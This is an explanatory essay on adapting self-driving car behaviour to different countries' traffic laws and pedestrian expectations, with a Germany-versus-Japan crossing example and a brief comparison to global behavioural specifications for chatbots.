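Traffic law changes more abruptly at a border than people's habits do. For example, people walk across the Rhine between Strasbourg in France and Kehl in Germany to shop. A car set to expect far fewer people to cross on red as soon as it reached the German side could misjudge a pedestrian it had passed in Strasbourg ten minutes earlier. Near a border, a car should switch to the new law at the line but use the more cautious of the two countries' assumptions about pedestrians. It also shouldn't change settings during an encounter, because a driver who has just seen it begin to give way will expect it to finish.

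Regulators are already dealing with the legal part of this problem for automated lane-keeping, a more limited system that has had UN rules for several years. GlobalAutoRegs lists a proposal that manufacturers summarise how they assessed traffic rules and tested the system for each territory where it can be active. The proposal would also give authorities in those territories at least 30 days' notice before an approval. Industry associations objected to compulsory notice but were willing to share the documents during the approval process. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in September 2026 the UN working party adopted amendments clarifying the requirements for using such systems in several territories.

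The car also has to identify the local rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs, an expert from the standards body ISO asked the same working party how a vehicle should determine which rules apply to its category at a given place, day and time. If a lane is closed to cars from 7 to 9 on weekday mornings, a driver can simply read the sign, but an automated car must either read every such sign correctly or have an up-to-date digital copy of the rules, which many authorities don't publish.

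### What developers have done

Tesla ran into this problem in China, where it released driver assistance for city streets in February 2025. A month earlier, its chief executive, Elon Musk, had told investors that China wouldn't let the company take its video out of the country and that the US government wouldn't let it train the software in China. Tesla had therefore used videos of Chinese streets from the internet. Musk said bus lanes were among the biggest difficulties, because their hours vary and cameras trigger automatic fines. Soon after the release, Chinese owners posted about fines they had received. These mistakes had little to do with culture, since the software was breaking written rules.

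The Chinese owners were liable for the fines because they were still legally driving. Europe's rules for driver assistance also treat the person as the driver, and rely on them to follow national laws the system doesn't account for. According to EUR-Lex, the system needn't ensure that a manoeuvre is legal if the driver starts it. But the same text warns that drivers supervise less as a system gets better. This arrangement is therefore weakest when a very good system is wrong about one local rule, because the driver may have stopped checking.

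Tesla has also argued against local adaptation. While seeking approval from the Dutch vehicle authority in 2025, it complained that some European rules prescribed manoeuvres in too much detail, and that changing its software to follow them would make the cars less safe. This could be true of a particular rule, but a company that wanted to avoid the expense of a European version could make the same argument, so the regulator needs to see test results for both versions.

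Waymo's approach abroad is closer to keeping the same core software and preparing it for each place. In Tokyo, as in London, it started with human drivers. The Tokyo drivers came from the taxi company Nihon Kotsu and collected data on the city's streets. Baidu has used Hong Kong to gain experience of driving on the left before trying London. Both companies evidently think their existing software is worth keeping, but they say little in public about which settings they change, so outsiders can't tell whether a Waymo car in London will wait longer at a crossing than one in Phoenix.

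The British company Wayve says that one AI model can learn to drive in many countries. It reported in 2025 that after training mainly in Britain, its software needed only about 500 hours of American data to drive about as well in the United States. If a new country needs so little data, that greatly weakens one of the main arguments for separate specifications, that each country needs its own software. But an overall measure of driving quality doesn't show which habits the software learned. In 500 hours it may learn to keep right but not what to do at an unusual junction that comes up once a month.

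### Three questions for each setting

A developer can decide most cases by asking three questions about each setting:

1. Does the law require a particular value?
2. Does safety depend on matching what other people expect?
3. Would adapting the setting lower anyone's protection because of who they are?

If the law requires a value, the setting should follow local law. If it doesn't, and nobody's safety depends on matching expectations, the setting should stay in the core, because varying it would add tests without preventing any crashes. If safety does depend on expectations, the setting can become a local parameter, unless the answer to the third question is yes. It then stays in the core, even if the adaptation is popular.

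The second question needs evidence from the road. Because someone at the company can always claim that local people expect a faster car, anyone who proposes a faster setting should have to show that it reduces hard braking, near misses or some other sign of danger. A survey of how passengers like to be driven wouldn't be evidence of this. Comfort is a decent reason to adjust how gently a car pulls away, but not how closely it passes a pedestrian.

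The third question is the most open to dispute. Making the car spare high-status people in countries where respondents favour them clearly fails. Giving cyclists more weight in one country than in another is harder to judge, because cycling is arguably something people do rather than who they are. But it seems better to count this as a failure too. Cyclists can avoid the risk only by giving up cycling, and a low weight would mainly harm children, who can't drive, and the many poor people who can't afford to. Britain's draft safety principles, which protect particular groups of road users, would support the same conclusion.

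The answers to the first and third questions can also conflict. If a country required cars to give some residents less protection than others, the company couldn't solve the problem by sorting settings. It would have to obey the law or stay out of the country.

### The crossing in Germany and Japan

When someone visibly wants to use a zebra crossing, drivers in Germany must approach at moderate speed and let them cross. Drivers in Japan must approach slowly enough to stop unless it is clear that nobody is about to cross, and must stop if somebody is. The two laws are so similar that most of the work is in the other settings.

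| Setting at a crossing without lights | Where it belongs | Germany and Japan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether to give way to someone about to cross | Local law | Yes in both |
| Passing a car that has stopped at the crossing | Local law | Germany forbids overtaking there; Japan requires a stop first |
| The car's assumed response time and strongest braking | Fixed core | The same, because they depend on the car |
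| The fastest pedestrian the car must be able to stop for | Fixed core | The same, and high enough for someone who runs |
| Age, sex and status of the person waiting | Fixed core | Never a reason for less protection |
| How early to brake for someone waiting | Local parameter | Earlier where few drivers stop |
| How long to wait for someone who doesn't move | Local parameter | To be measured in each place |

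The rule on giving way belongs with local law, even though it is the same in both countries. If the developer put it in the core and later entered a country with a different rule, an engineer would have to edit the part of the specification that everybody had agreed not to change.

The fastest pedestrian speed for which the car prepares should be the same in every country. People in Japan often hurry across at the end of a green light, but that doesn't justify a separate value here, because this crossing has no lights. Speeds also differ widely within Japan. Hell and colleagues report that at crossings without lights there, people walked at 2.4 metres per second without an island in the middle of the road and 1.5 with one. The car can see an island, and once a person is walking, it can measure their speed directly. Preparing for the fastest speed adds little delay at a marked crossing, since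 the car has to slow down for anyone waiting. On an ordinary street, the car would have to slow to 9 km/h beside every kerb where somebody stands 3 metres away, so regulators would have to accept some risk from people who run out.

Braking early is a good parameter to set locally because it changes what other people understand without changing who goes first. From 40 km/h, a car that brakes at 4 metres per second squared stops in 15 metres and 2.8 seconds. At 2 metres per second squared, it needs 31 metres and 5.6 seconds. The gentler stop delays the passenger by only 1.4 seconds but gives the driver behind and the pedestrian twice as long to notice, which is most useful where nobody expects the car to stop.

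It is less clear that each country should have a single value. In 2024 the Japan Automobile Federation found that 87% of drivers stopped for pedestrians in Nagano prefecture, but only about 32% did in neighbouring Toyama. A setting based on the national figure of 53% would match neither prefecture. The national figure was 8.6% six years earlier, so any national setting should also have a fixed date for measuring the rate again.

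The waiting time shows how a value based on the average can fail the third question. Suppose that after a car stops, most pedestrians set off within 2 seconds, but some old people need 5 because they check that the car has really stopped. If a developer set the wait at 3 seconds, which is reasonable for the average pedestrian, the car would start to move just as these old people stepped off the kerb. The car should therefore wait long enough for slow starters everywhere, and only the time beyond that should vary from place to place. It should also move off slowly enough to stop again.

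The developer needs to find these values through trials, because they can't be copied from a questionnaire. For the waiting time, the developer could try 5, 7 and 9 seconds at a few crossings in each country, with a safety driver on board, and count how often a pedestrian steps out after the car has started to move. If the results were the same in Germany and Japan, the setting could go back into the core, which would make the remaining parameters easier to test.

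### One document for every country

Developers of general-purpose AI models mostly use one behavioural document for the whole world, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in various countries to rank possible answers to contentious requests, then compared their rankings with the document's recommendations. People mostly agreed with the document, and OpenAI changed some passages where they didn't. The survey was a reasonable way to find unpopular rules, but it was too small to compare countries. If 20 countries had taken part equally, each would have had 50 people and a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Chatbots also need national settings less than self-driving cars do. A pedestrian can't adjust an approaching car, but a chatbot's user can ask for a different style or for local conventions, and the Model Spec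 lets users change many defaults while keeping other rules fixed.

One specification doesn't guarantee the same behaviour in every language, however. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 language models on dilemmas based on the Moral Machine in more than 100 languages. How closely the models' choices matched human ones varied considerably between languages. Ng and Kasneci's robot cases showed similar variation. Nobody had chosen these differences as local settings. A developer who wants one standard for everyone has to test it in each language.
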